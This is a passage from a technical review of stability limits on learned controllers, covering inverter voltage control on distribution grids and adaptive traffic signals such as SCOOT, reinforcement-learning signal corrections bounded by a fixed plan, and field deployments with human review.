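Under the direct rule, the inverter absorbs reactive power when the voltage is high. This lowers the voltage, so the inverter absorbs less at the next step and the voltage rises again. These swings shrink only if the loop gain is below 1. The final error is 4%/(1 + gain), so a steeper response leaves less error, but keeping the gain below 1 leaves more than half of the original 4%.

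Farivar, Chen and Low (2013), in *Equilibrium and dynamics of local voltage control in distribution systems*, had shown that inverters following local rules of this kind jointly solve one optimisation problem for the whole network, although none has the data to solve it alone. If the voltages settle, they settle at the problem's only solution. Zhou and colleagues found that the condition for reaching this solution is restrictive under the direct rule, and prevents the steeper responses that would hold the voltage closer to its target. They designed two incremental schemes that move the voltages towards the same solution under much looser conditions. The first gets only close to the solution, while the second reaches it and is simpler to compute.

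The plain incremental rule in the table removes the error completely and allows loop gains up to 2. Most of the learned voltage controllers below build on it. The network constrains them through the total gain, as with the ten controllers earlier. If *K* is the diagonal matrix of the inverters' gains, the voltage errors shrink when

0 ≺ *K* ≺ 2*X*⁻¹

The curved signs compare matrices instead of numbers. The condition means that for every pattern of voltage errors across the network, the combined loop gain of all the inverters must lie between 0 and 2. Ten inverters at nearly the same point, each with a loop gain of 0.3 that is harmless on its own, break this condition because their combined gain is about 3 when all ten voltages are high together.

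*Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015) gives a similar condition for the direct rule and concludes that droop control is more likely to be unstable on large networks, where slopes must be very gentle. According to *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017), the highest safe slope tends to be lower on longer lines, and giving every inverter the same slope makes instability more likely.

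A common bound on slope can also be needlessly cautious. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2021) gives the sensitivities for a small example with two inverters. The second inverter affects its own voltage almost five times as much as the first affects its own. If both must have the same bound, their slopes have to stay below about 2. Bounds chosen separately to give the two policies the largest joint range are roughly 7.3 for the first inverter, more than three times the common bound, and 1.5 for the second, a quarter below it.

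### A condition on the slope of a learned policy

A neural network's response need not be proportional to the error. It may be gentle for small errors and steep for large ones, so the network has no single gain. The condition on gains therefore becomes a condition on the slope of the response at every voltage.

Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, first proved a version for inverters that adjust continuously. It is enough there that each policy is strictly decreasing outside the permitted band, so that a higher voltage always means a stronger push downwards, and that the push has no upper limit. Real inverters adjust in steps, and a step can overshoot. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, extended the theorem to steps of length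 Δ*T*, in which inverter *i* changes its output by Δ*T* · *u_i*(*v_i*). They assume that:

- the simplified model above holds, and *v*_env stays constant while the voltages recover;
- each policy *u_i* depends only on the local voltage, changes smoothly, and is zero inside the permitted band;
- outside the band, the slopes satisfy −(2/Δ*T*)*X*⁻¹ ≺ ∂*u*/∂*v* ≺ 0;
- the correction grows without limit as the voltage error grows.

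Then, from any starting point, all the voltages converge to the permitted band. The theorem does not say how long this takes.

The proof is simplest for one inverter outside the band. Its correction *u* changes the voltage by *X*Δ*T* · *u*. The next correction differs from *u* by the slope times that change in voltage. Because the slope lies between −2/(*X*Δ*T*) and 0, the difference equals −*c* · *u* for some *c* between 0 and 2, so the next correction is (1 − *c*)*u*, which is smaller in size than *u*. The corrections keep shrinking until none is needed. For a whole network, Feng and colleagues measure the size of the corrections with a single number that accounts for the sensitivities, and show that this number, called a Lyapunov function, falls at every step.

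The lower bound on the slope depends on the time between steps. On a test network with 13 connection points, Feng and colleagues calculate that their trained policies meet the condition if the inverters update more than 0.82 times a second. The same policies would lose the guarantee if the inverters updated every two seconds. Many inverters update thousands of times a second, which makes the lower bound so loose that almost any decreasing policy satisfies it.

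The theorem doesn't cover a hard cap on the correction. Once the correction reaches δ, it stops growing, which breaks the last assumption, and its slope becomes zero, which breaks the one before. Capped controllers can still be stable. In the example with ten controllers, a cap combined with a gain of 0.15 brought the error to zero from any starting point. The gain secured convergence there, while the cap only slowed the return from large errors. A small cap on a network with a steep slope therefore limits the size of the corrections but doesn't ensure that the error converges.

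### Tests with and without the slope condition

Feng and colleagues compared three policies on a simulated network with 123 connection points and 14 controllers. The first was a neural network built so that its response could only decrease as voltage rose. The second was an ordinary neural network trained with the same reinforcement learning method, and the third was a straight-line response with a trained slope. They ran 500 scenarios in which voltages began 5 to 15% away from their rated value, with one step per second.

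The constrained network brought the voltages back within 5% in every scenario, taking 32 steps on average, compared with 41 for the straight-line policy. The ordinary network failed in about 63% of scenarios, leaving at least one voltage outside that range after 100 steps. It failed in only about 4% on the smaller grid with 13 points, so its performance there was a poor guide to its performance on the larger grid. The constrained network's success in every scenario is more convincing because the simulations used the grid's full nonlinear equations rather than the simplified model behind the theorem.

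The constraint may also have slowed control. On the 123-point grid, the ordinary network needed an average of 29 steps in the scenarios where it succeeded. The gap was much wider on a more detailed model of the 13-point grid, which included all three phases of the current. There the ordinary network succeeded about a third of the time and averaged 5 steps when it did, while the constrained network averaged 15. These averages do not cover the same scenarios, and the ordinary network may simply have succeeded in the easier ones. Feng and colleagues nevertheless see a trade-off between a guarantee of stability and the flexibility of the network.

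Cui and colleagues reached a similar result on a standard 33-point test grid, with slope bounds chosen separately for each inverter. Ordinary neural networks produced large, unstable voltage swings, even though they had been trained to reduce them. Networks with bounded slopes settled, at an average cost of 0.36, compared with 0.38 when all the inverters had the same bound and 0.44 for straight-line responses. The study also capped the size of each correction. If that cap applied to the ordinary networks too, as the set-up implies, the test shows that a cap on size does not stop controllers from swinging against one another on a realistic grid, as in the arithmetic example with ten controllers.

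### When the disturbance never stops

In these tests, the disturbance happens once and the controllers then have time to recover. On a real grid, demand and sunshine change all the time, so the voltage error never quite reaches zero and the best available guarantee is again a bound. *Network-Cognizant Voltage Droop Control for Distribution Grids* (2017), for instance, proves that if the combined gain is below 1, voltage changes stay bounded whenever changes in uncontrolled power do.

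Such a bound is worth more than the one in the example with ten controllers, as work by Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, makes clear. If the gains satisfy 0 ≺ *K* ≺ 2*X*⁻¹ and no single step of outside change moves the voltages by more than *r*, the error in the long run is at most

√(λ_max/λ_min) · *r* / (1 − ρ)

Here λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of *X*, which describe how unevenly the network responds to different patterns of reactive power, and ρ is the fraction of the error that may remain after each step. In calmer weather *r* is smaller, and the bound shrinks with it, down to zero. The controllers themselves produce the swing of 10δ, so it continues even in perfectly calm weather.

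Dong and Cui's inverters also keep learning while they run. Each records its own voltage for a while, uses the record to calculate how a change in its gain would affect a cost for the whole network, and adjusts the gain slightly. The inverters don't need to communicate, because inverter *i* affects the voltage at *j* exactly as much as *j* affects the voltage at *i*, so each can calculate its effect on the others from its own measurements. The calculation is exact only in the simplified model with no outside disturbance.

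Dong and Cui simulated 30 days on the 33-point grid, with load and solar data from a working distribution system and one adjustment per minute. Voltages were outside the 5% band for an average of 20.77 minutes a day with fixed gains and 0.90 minutes with adaptive gains. The fixed gains were the adaptive inverters' starting values, and they suited the afternoon load poorly, so part of the difference is due to their initial tuning.

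Each gain can move only within a preset range, and the proof assumes that every combination of gains in those ranges satisfies the slope condition. This limits how strongly an inverter reacts to an error, so the inverter can still make a large correction when the error is large. Setting the ranges requires at least rough knowledge of the grid's sensitivities, although the learning itself does not use them. Cui and colleagues assume that a utility can estimate these sensitivities from smart-meter data, but Feng and colleagues point out that utilities often do not know them exactly because they reconfigure their networks frequently.

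The proofs do not carry over directly to traffic signals, because the effects between junctions are asymmetric and delayed. A longer green at the southern junction adds cars to the northern queue, but a longer green at the northern junction affects the southern queue only when the road between them is full. Cars also need 20 seconds to drive from one light to the next. The distinction between size and slope still applies. A policy that gives 35 seconds of green to a queue of nine cars and 45 seconds to a queue of ten obeys a deviation limit of 5 seconds, yet one extra car changes its response by the full range the limit allows. For signals with such policies, an engineer cannot determine from the deviation limit alone whether neighbouring junctions will settle down or keep triggering changes in each other.

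## What have small adjustments achieved in deployed traffic signals?

Traffic engineers had to deal with interacting junctions long before learned signal controllers existed. One of their answers was SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique), a British system that continually changes signal timings, but only by a few seconds at a time. The split is each phase's share of the cycle. The government's Transport and Road Research Laboratory began work on SCOOT in 1973, and over 350 towns and cities now use it, according to TRL Software's *SCOOT®*, its developer's product page.

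The traffic signal system SCOOT makes most of its decisions junction by junction and caps the size of each one. Engineers wrote its original traffic model and its rules for choosing timings by hand, so in that form it is not a learned controller. Its execution is also not decentralised, since one computer receives measurements from every junction. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) explains the choice of small steps and reports tests of the system in two cities.

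### A plan that evolves

Wire loops in the road, usually at the far end of the street from the lights, detect approaching cars. From these readings and the usual driving time, the computer estimates the queue at each stop line. It also stores a set of timings for the area. If nothing altered them, they would run as a fixed-time plan, but three procedures keep adjusting them. The UK government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999) gives the step sizes:

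- Just before each change of phase, the split procedure can move the change by 1 to 4 seconds, earlier or later, to relieve the most heavily loaded approach.
- Once per cycle, the offset procedure can shift all the phase changes at a junction by 4 seconds relative to its neighbours. It compares the predicted queues and stops on the streets that connect them.
- Every five minutes, or every two and a half when the cycle is lengthening quickly, the cycle procedure can change the cycle length of a whole group of junctions by 4, 8 or 16 seconds. The target is about 90% of capacity at the busiest junction.

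All junctions in a group share one cycle length, though some may run at exactly half of it, so their timings cannot drift apart like those of the neighbours with 92-second and 90-second cycles. Their offsets can still change. If two neighbours shift in opposite directions, the offset between them changes by 8 seconds in one cycle.

Each split adjustment has a temporary and a permanent part. The temporary part moves the coming change of phase, to deal with random variation from cycle to cycle. The permanent part is a smaller change to the stored timings. Suppose that a temporary change of 4 seconds leaves a permanent change of 1 second. In the running example, if only the end of the north–south green moves and the stored green starts at 40 seconds, four cycles might go like this:

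| Cycle | End of green | Green shown (seconds) | Stored green afterwards (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 seconds later | 44 | 41 |
| 2 | 4 seconds later | 45 | 42 |
| 3 | on schedule | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 4 seconds earlier | 38 | 41 |

One busy cycle changes the stored green only slightly, while a lasting change in traffic gradually moves it. Within a single cycle, this works like a deviation limit with the stored timing as the baseline, but the baseline moves over time. After 15 busy cycles in a row, or about 22 minutes, the stored green would have risen from 40 seconds to 55, and no rule would return it to 40. Under Wu and colleagues' limit, with δ = 5, the green could never exceed 45 seconds.

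Over longer periods, SCOOT limits how fast signal timings can change and keeps them within wide bounds, but it does not tie them to a fixed plan. Engineers set a minimum length for each green and a range for the cycle, typically from 30 or 40 seconds up to 90 or 120. If SCOOT took the largest steps as often as possible, the cycle could grow from 40 seconds to 120 in about 12 minutes. TRL Software's *SCOOT® Version History* lists several software faults, fixed in 2016, that could make a phase shorter than its minimum or longer than its maximum, including some in the split and offset procedures.

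SCOOT's adjustments are small except when a junction switches between the full cycle and half of it, which makes its timings jump. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that this may disrupt traffic, so they designed SCOOT to avoid frequent switches and to let engineers forbid them at particular junctions.

### The case for small steps

Earlier responsive systems changed whole signal plans at once. Some chose a plan from a library based on measured traffic, and later ones calculated new plans while running. Frequent plan changes often disrupted traffic, and neither kind of system worked as well as changing plans by time of day, according to the 1999 Traffic Advisory Leaflet. Hunt and colleagues give three reasons to expect better results from small steps.

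One advantage of small adjustments is that they avoid the delay caused by switching signal plans. When a plan changes, each junction is usually at the wrong point in its new cycle, and bringing the junctions back into step takes time. *Five methods changing fixed time traffic signal plans* reports that the two best methods added an average of 14 seconds of delay per vehicle, and the others at least 36. If the new plan saved each later car 5 seconds, offsetting the delay to each car caught in the changeover would take nearly three later cars with the best methods and at least seven with the others. Hunt and colleagues conclude that a new plan must run for at least ten or fifteen minutes to be worthwhile.

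A plan that has to run that long needs a traffic forecast for the same period, and the second reason for small steps is to avoid such forecasts. They are difficult because random variation hides the underlying trend. With small steps, the computer only has to estimate whether a few seconds more or less would help now, and it can revise that estimate in the next cycle.

The third is tolerance of mistakes. A few poor decisions matter little when each changes the timings by a few seconds and later decisions can reverse it. SCOOT also usually identifies and ignores faulty detectors before the timings go seriously wrong, whereas a bad plan calculated from their data might run for several minutes.

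This last argument is strongest for errors that cancel out. But a detector that always counts too many cars pushes the green the same way in every cycle. With the step sizes in the table, it could add 15 seconds to the green in 22 minutes, and the drift would stop only when the false counts balanced or the green reached a bound. The small steps give the fault-checking program time to find the problem.

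### The trials in Glasgow and Coventry

The Laboratory tested SCOOT at 62 signals: 40 in central Glasgow, 9 along Foleshill Road (a main road into Coventry) and 13 in Spon End (in Coventry's western suburbs). It compared SCOOT with up-to-date fixed-time plans. Engineers had prepared most of these plans with TRANSYT, a program that searches for the timings with the least delay, and adjusted them where they saw problems. The comparison was demanding because TRANSYT plans had raised average speeds in Glasgow by about 16% in an earlier experiment.

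Each method controlled the signals for about ten working days. In four periods of each day, four instrumented cars drove sixteen set routes at the speed of the surrounding traffic and recorded the distance covered every second. The researchers weighted these journeys by traffic counts and, where the data allowed, corrected for differences in traffic volume between days. The table gives the average travel time per kilometre.

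| Area | Period | Fixed-time plans (seconds) | SCOOT (seconds) | Time saved | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Glasgow | Morning peak | 245 | 248 | −1% | no |
| Central Glasgow | Off-peak | 302 | 280 | 7% | yes |
| Central Glasgow | Evening peak | 263 | 248 | 6% | yes |
| Foleshill Road | Morning peak | 135 | 128 | 5% | no |
| Foleshill Road | Off-peak | 123 | 118 | 4% | yes |
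| Foleshill Road | Evening peak | 151 | 139 | 8% | yes |

In Spon End, there was no significant difference in any period.

These are savings in total journey time. Where junctions are far apart, most of that is driving time, which signals cannot reduce. Hunt and colleagues estimated the delay at signals by comparing journey times with the time needed at cruising speed. By this estimate, SCOOT cut delay by about 12% in Glasgow and 27% on Foleshill Road. Junctions on Foleshill Road are almost three times as far apart, and waiting takes up only about a fifth of the journey, compared with half in Glasgow. A similar saving in journey time was therefore a larger share of the delay. On St Vincent Street, a Glasgow shopping street where parked vehicles often blocked traffic, SCOOT cut off-peak delay by about 27%.

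In Spon End, SCOOT reduced delay at most junctions, but problems at two others, unrelated to the size of SCOOT's steps, cancelled out the gain. At one, a right-turn arrow came on in every cycle although drivers needed it only in the morning peak, and journeys took 15% longer than under the usual control. At the other, engineers had chosen the full cycle instead of half, so each pedestrian crossing stopped the main traffic for longer, and journeys took 11% longer in the evening peak. After staff corrected these and some related settings, the 15% loss fell to about 2% and the 11% loss became a 3% gain.

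Hunt and colleagues estimate that delay in Spon End would have fallen by 5% if these corrections had been in place throughout, though this reduction is not statistically significant. They estimate an overall cut of about 12% for the 62 signals. Weighting the areas by their number of signals gives roughly the same result whether Spon End counts as 5% or as zero.

The trials are good evidence that a system of small adjustments can beat well-prepared fixed plans. They do not show how much the small steps contributed, because SCOOT also had live traffic measurements and the fixed plans did not. If SCOOT had used the same measurements but been allowed to move a phase change by 20 seconds at once, its saving might have been larger or smaller than 12%. Hunt and colleagues did not test this by running the same program with different caps on different days. Systems that switched whole plans had disappointing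 results, which indirectly supports small steps, although those systems also differed from SCOOT in other ways. The surveys measured journey times, not how well SCOOT tolerates faulty detectors or how predictable drivers found the lights.

Later trials often found larger savings, but they compared SCOOT with whatever plans a city already had, which may have been years out of date. The 1999 leaflet reports 14% less delay in Toronto, rising to 61% less after a baseball game, and 20% and 38% less in two areas of São Paulo. When Leicester replaced six-year-old plans at 39 signals with new fixed ones, peak journey times fell by about 16% without any responsive control. From this and other limited evidence, Hunt and colleagues estimate that SCOOT would save over 20% of delay compared with plans three to five years old. Part of SCOOT's advantage therefore comes from keeping plans current, which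 otherwise took staff one or two weeks per junction. ITS International's *TfL expands SCOOT adaptive traffic management* reports an average of 12.84% less delay across 600 junctions in London, based on validated modelling.

### Switching SCOOT on in stages

Hunt and colleagues think that engineers would probably have found the problems in Spon End before the survey with more time during installation. The procedure they recommend allows for such checks. Engineers can switch between SCOOT's six levels of optimisation, numbered 0 to 5, while the system is running.

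At level 0, the signals follow a fixed-time plan while engineers compare the computer's estimated queues with those on the street. Level 1 allows only the split to change, level 2 only the offset, and level 3 both. Level 4 adds the cycle length, and level 5 also lets junctions switch between full and half cycles. Hunt and colleagues suggest starting a new installation with split changes, one junction at a time, then adding offset changes and then cycle length changes.

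The levels restrict which timings SCOOT may change, and the step sizes restrict how far it may change them. The suggested order matches the FHWA guide's ranking, from the least disruptive kind of change to the most. If a decision does not arrive in time, the stored timings stay unchanged. Those timings may already differ a lot from the original plan, so keeping them does not restore a plan that an engineer has approved.

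### Larger steps in later versions

SCOOT's developers have since relaxed its limits several times. Version 2.5, released in 1994, allowed larger changes when the cycle was longer than 120 seconds, according to the earlier Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1995). Version 3.1, from 1996, allowed them at long cycle lengths and during incidents.

A fixed cap per cycle is more restrictive when cycles are long. Under a cap of 4 seconds per cycle, a junction with a 120-second cycle can move its offset only half as far in an hour as one with a 60-second cycle, because it completes 30 cycles instead of 60. A crash can also change traffic much faster than adjustments of a few seconds per cycle can follow. Version 7.0 relaxed the split limit again. TRL Software says this allows larger changes "without the compromises", but does not specify what they were.

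The developers have also moved away from the original argument against forecasts. SCOOT's Version 8 AI predicts traffic up to 30 minutes ahead, according to TRL Software's launch announcement. According to Kettell's *Global Collaboration in Adaptive Traffic Control*, SCOOT 8 also uses machine learning in its traffic model and is moving towards choosing between control strategies automatically. Better forecasts could justify larger, earlier changes, but a wrong forecast would then do more damage before the system corrected it. TRL Software still presents restraint as an advantage, describing SCOOT on its product page as responding rapidly "but not so rapidly that it is unstable".

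London plans to replace SCOOT with FUSION, a system that Yunex Traffic developed with the city's transport authority. In *Next-gen adaptive traffic management*, Yunex's Andy Hamilton says that SCOOT "was starting to break down" in heavier traffic during trials, while delay rose more steadily under FUSION. According to Intertraffic's *Yunex adaptive flow*, Hamilton reported that journey times in a later Hampshire trial were 3 to 14% shorter under FUSION than under SCOOT. But FUSION also forecasts traffic five to ten minutes ahead and coordinates decisions across a whole region, so these results do not show whether SCOOT performed worse because of its small steps.

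## What happened when learned traffic signals were held close to a fixed plan?

SCOOT keeps adjusting its stored timings, so after a busy hour the signals may be far from any plan that an engineer approved. Wu and colleagues' learned signals cannot drift like this, because every green stays within δ of a plan that stays fixed while the signals run. As far as they knew, theirs was the first system to set whole cycles at several junctions that are each controlled independently.

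Wu and colleagues' project grew out of serious congestion in a metropolitan area that they do not name. Two of the four researchers worked for ELAN, an electronics company, and the other two for Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. Academia Sinica's *Brochure 2020* (2020) describes a plan to control signals in Taoyuan, in northern Taiwan, by reinforcement learning, using cameras that ELAN had installed at five junctions. Wu and colleagues also studied five junctions, probably the same ones.

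### Constraints from the street

The system had to keep working when cameras failed. A policy that adjusts green times to measured queues has no input when its camera fails, so each junction needed timings that don't depend on measurements. Each junction also had to make decisions without data from the others.

Training examples are scarce because each controller sets all its green times at the start of the cycle, so that countdowns can be shown. With cycles of 100 to 200 seconds, which can occur on a major avenue, a controller produces only 18 to 36 examples an hour, compared with 720 for one that decides every 5 seconds whether to stay green.

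The policies also had to learn from recorded data, because trying out poor timings on real drivers is often unacceptable and an accurate simulator of a road network is expensive and slow. Wu and colleagues used a simulator to find a good fixed plan, then trained the policies only on records of that plan in operation. In their experiment, these records also came from the simulator, a commercial program called VISSIM, so the experiment tested learning from limited data but not from the faulty and incomplete records that real cameras produce.

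### Finding the plan

The plan is a list of 14 phase lengths, because the five junctions have 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2 phases. Wu and colleagues searched for a good list with evolution strategies, a family of methods that improve a solution by testing random changes to it:

1. Start from the plan the city already uses.
2. Draw ten sets of random changes and pair each with its opposite, so that if one adds 4 seconds to a phase, the other subtracts 4. This gives 20 trial plans.
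3. Run every trial plan in the simulator and rank them by average waiting time.
4. Shift the plan towards the changes that ranked well and away from those that ranked badly.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, if θ is the list of phase lengths, step 4 is

θ ← θ + α · (1/*n*σ) · Σ *F_i* ε_i

where ε_i is the *i*-th set of changes, *F_i* its score from the ranking, *n* the number of trial plans, σ the typical size of a change and α the step size.

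All five junctions had to keep the same cycle length, which random changes to their phases would soon upset. The search therefore picks one junction, draws random changes for its phases and adds them up. If the total is −2 seconds, the changes at every other junction must also total −2 seconds, so the last phase at each one is adjusted to make up the difference. For example, if the first phase at a two-phase junction gains 1 second, the second must lose 3.

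After 30 rounds, or 600 simulator runs, average waiting time had fallen by about 25%. Early rounds showed that the existing cycle was too long. Giving a larger share of the cycle to two busy phases at the first junction also helped. The resulting plan needs no cameras, so a junction can fall back on it when its camera fails.

### Learning the corrections

In the second stage, each junction's policy learns a correction Δt to every phase of this plan, within the limit δ. The limit was meant to make the signals more predictable and trustworthy. It was also meant to keep training from getting stuck on timings much worse than the plan that had produced the data, which could easily happen when Wu and colleagues let policies choose whole phase lengths.

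They attribute this to coordination. A good plan staggers the green lights so that traffic can move from one junction to the next, and the share of possible timings that achieve this shrinks as the number of junctions grows. A policy that starts from *b* already has this staggering, and the limit stops the policy from moving far from it.

The underlying learning method is MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). It trains a second neural network, the critic, alongside each policy. The critic takes as input what every junction observed and did, and estimates how much reward an action will bring in the long run. Training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. After training, the signals run without the critics.

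Training on records makes the critic unreliable for actions the records don't contain. If the plan always gave 40 seconds of green, no record shows what happens with 45 seconds, let alone 70. The critic has to extrapolate, and if its estimate is too high, the policy moves towards a bad action. With a simulator, the policy would try the action and the critic would learn from the result, but records cannot correct the mistake. A small δ keeps the policy close to actions in the records.

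Wu and colleagues made two further changes. The first, batch augmentation, takes several examples from each recorded cycle. Suppose a record shows the traffic every 10 seconds and the first phase has 40 seconds of green. The part of the record that starts 10 seconds into the green shows what would follow if a 30-second green began with the traffic at that moment. Starting at 0, 10, 20 and 30 seconds gives four examples instead of one.

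This trick works only for the first phase, because a record that starts later in the cycle leaves the first phase out. For the other phases, a separate network learns the average reward while each phase is running, which every recorded step can help to train. The critic then combines these averages, weighting each phase by its length:

Σ ((*b_i* + Δt_i)/ℓ) · *Q̄_i* ≈ Σ (*b_i*/ℓ) · *Q̄_i*

Here *Q̄_i* is the average reward during phase *i* and ℓ is the length of the cycle. The right-hand side leaves the correction out of the weights, which is reasonable only if Δt is small compared with *b*. Ignoring a 5-second correction misstates the weight by an eighth of its planned value for a planned green of 40 seconds, and by half for one of 10 seconds, the shortest phase that the search for the plan allowed. A larger δ would give the policy more freedom but make the critic's estimates worse, which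 Wu and colleagues describe as a trade-off between flexibility and efficient learning.

The second change, surrogate reward clipping, guards against overfitting, in which a policy exploits accidents of the records that will not recur. Each junction's reward becomes a mixture of the result for the whole network and its own result, with its own result capped:

α · *r*_network + (1 − α) · min(*r*_own, *c*)

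The rewards are negative waiting times. If *c* corresponds to a 20-second wait, a junction's controller gets credit for cutting the junction's average wait from 25 seconds to 20, but no extra credit for cutting it further to 15. The controller therefore has little incentive to shorten its own junction's wait in ways that make traffic worse across the network. A designer can set *c* from past rewards, for instance at their third quartile.

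### What the simulation showed

The simulation covered the half hour from 17:30 to 18:00, when congestion was worst. MADDPG on its own never beat the fixed plan it started from. With batch augmentation, it achieved shorter waiting times, but they soon rose again as training continued. Clipping prevented this rise, which matters because a designer who has only recorded data cannot test the policy to find out when to stop training.

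With the limit, augmentation and clipping together, waiting time fell by 15% compared with the new fixed plan. The two stages left 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64 of the original waiting time, a reduction of 36%. (Wu and colleagues also give the second-stage reduction as 16% and the total as 35% in places.)

The new fixed plan accounts for 25 of the 36 percentage points, so a city could have had more than two-thirds of the benefit by replacing its old plan, without a learned controller running the signals. The small learned corrections added a further 15%, measured against a demanding baseline, because the search had just tuned the fixed plan for the same half hour. That is close to the 12% cut in delay that Hunt and colleagues estimated for SCOOT against well-prepared plans. But SCOOT achieved its saving on real streets over several weeks, while the learned corrections were tested in a simulation of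 one half hour at one site.

### How much of this was due to the limit?

Wu and colleagues do not give the value of δ they used. The approximation in the critic suggests a few seconds, but how well a neighbour can predict the signals depends on the exact figure. A 40-second green could last between 38 and 42 seconds if δ = 2, but between 25 and 55 if δ = 15.

The paper describes what augmentation and clipping each contributed, but gives no separate saving for the limit. It attributes the failure of plain MADDPG to poorly constrained actions, which is plausible, but MADDPG also lacked the other two changes. The limit's effect would be hard to isolate because augmentation relies on small corrections. If the full method did worse without the limit, the cause could be uncoordinated signals or a critic whose approximation no longer held. Running the full method with several values of δ would at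 least show where performance begins to fall.

Later work casts doubt on whether learned signals need a plan to coordinate. In *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025) simulated seven junctions on a real road. Each policy saw only its own junction and could choose among up to eight phases. Travel times were shorter than under the coordinated control used on that road, by 2% in the main direction and 24% in the other. Early experiments in *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) suggest that junctions running copies of one policy can produce green waves without direct coordination.

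Kwesiga and colleagues trained their policies by trial and error in a simulator, so they did not have the shortage of data that Wu and colleagues faced. Staying close to a plan may be most useful when a policy has to learn from records. One of the 2020 researchers, I-Hau Yeh, later worked on *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, which trains in a simulator and uses no fixed plan.

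### Is the system more trustworthy?

Wu and colleagues argue that the limit protects the network when other junctions do not respond as expected. It restricts how much one controller can rely on another's behaviour. On the road between two junctions in the earlier example, each second of green lets in one car and there is room for 40 more. Suppose the southern controller learned in training to stretch its green to 60 seconds because the northern one always did the same. If the northern camera fails and that junction goes back to its planned 40 seconds, 20 extra cars enter the road in every cycle, and the road fills after two cycles, or three minutes. With δ = 5, only five extra cars enter per cycle, and the road takes eight cycles, or 12 minutes, to fill.

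The argument is weaker when the neighbour breaks the limit. If a fault leaves the northern junction with 10 seconds of green per cycle, the road gains 30 cars a cycle while the southern controller follows the plan. The southern controller could prevent this by holding traffic back, but under the limit it can cut its green only from 40 seconds to 35, so the road still gains 25 cars a cycle.

Wu and colleagues report no trial of either kind. None of their results covers a junction that fails, freezes or departs from the policy it trained with. They also report no test with a camera switched off, although that was one of the problems they set out to solve. In their simulator, they could easily have held one junction at its plan, or at the largest permitted correction, and measured the queues around it for several values of δ. They therefore support their claim about blockages only with reasoning,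 and they do not define a tolerable level of risk.

### Keeping the cycles equal

Wu and colleagues require equal cycle lengths in the second stage as well as the first, but do not explain how policies that cannot communicate would meet the requirement.

The limit does not ensure that neighbouring junctions stay in step, because δ applies to each phase separately and the corrections add up. With δ = 5, the five-phase junction could lengthen its cycle by 25 seconds while a two-phase neighbour shortened its own by 10. They would be 35 seconds out of step after one cycle.

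One remedy that needs no communication is to make the corrections at each junction add up to zero, so that every cycle keeps its planned length whatever the other junctions do. But a two-phase junction, like three of the five in the study, could then only move seconds from one phase to the other, and no junction could respond to heavy traffic with a longer cycle.

Later designs take similar approaches. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) divides a fixed total time among the four phases of a cycle. *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025) fixes the cycle, the offsets and the left-turn phases, and learns only how to split the remaining time between the two roads, within upper and lower bounds. This design uses a single policy for the whole region, which could have coordinated varying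 cycle lengths, but it still keeps them fixed.

### Learned signals on real roads

Most learned signals still exist only in simulation. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Traffic-R1* that field deployment "remains rare", and Kwesiga and colleagues call reinforcement learning "largely untested" on the complex timing plans that real junctions use. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) adds that researchers have not tested trained policies enough under changing traffic. A few cities do run learned signals, some of them in large systems.

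Taoyuan has one of the largest traffic signal systems that are clearly based on reinforcement learning. According to the Taoyuan City Transportation Bureau's press release *桃園智慧交通受國內外大獎肯定* (2025), the system controls more than 90 junctions near motorway interchanges and on main roads. The bureau reports that the system cut average delay from stopping by 19% and travel time by 5% in congested periods. The bureau planned to add 13 junctions by the end of 2026. The release says the signals adjust to measured traffic but does not mention a limit on the adjustments.

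RisingStar, a company that built earlier systems in the city, describes a decentralised pilot at five junctions on Zhongzheng East Road in *First Implementation of A.I. Signal Control in Taiwan*. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* later simulated the same road. In the pilot, average delay from stopping fell from 49.3 to 39.7 seconds. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in traffic could account for part of the difference. RisingStar also reports that weekday peak travel times fell by about 15% on a longer road where tests began in March 2020.

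RisingStar's page *Core Technology* describes a trained controller that calculates each green directly from current traffic, without preset expert rules. This appears to be quite different from making small corrections to a plan. The stated safeguards are tests in many simulated scenarios before installation and a fallback routine for when detectors, data links or control equipment fail. The signals may still have minimum and maximum greens, since neither the page nor the press release is a technical specification.

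It is unclear whether the 2020 design was ever used on real streets. ELAN now advertises a signal control system based on reinforcement learning that it developed with Academia Sinica, but its overview gives no field results and does not mention a limit on adjustments.

Zou and colleagues restrict their controller by requiring human approval. Their system, a language model trained partly by reinforcement learning, manages ten junctions in the business district of a large Chinese city. They consider it infeasible to let the model control the signals directly, because of safety and regulatory requirements. Each day, a forecasting program predicts the next day's traffic from 30 days of records, the model drafts a signal plan, and staff at the traffic authority review the plan before it is used. The model can make immediate changes only in response to incidents, under expert supervision. Wu and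 colleagues instead start from a plan they trust and limit how the learned policy may change it.

The model and human operators controlled the signals in alternate weeks for six weeks. In the evening peak, the average queue was 9.3% shorter in the model's weeks and the longest queue was 4.4% shorter. The staff time needed each day fell from over two hours to over half an hour. With only three weeks for each method, a few unusual evenings could have affected the result. The trial also provides limited evidence about unsupervised control, since experts had approved the routine plans.

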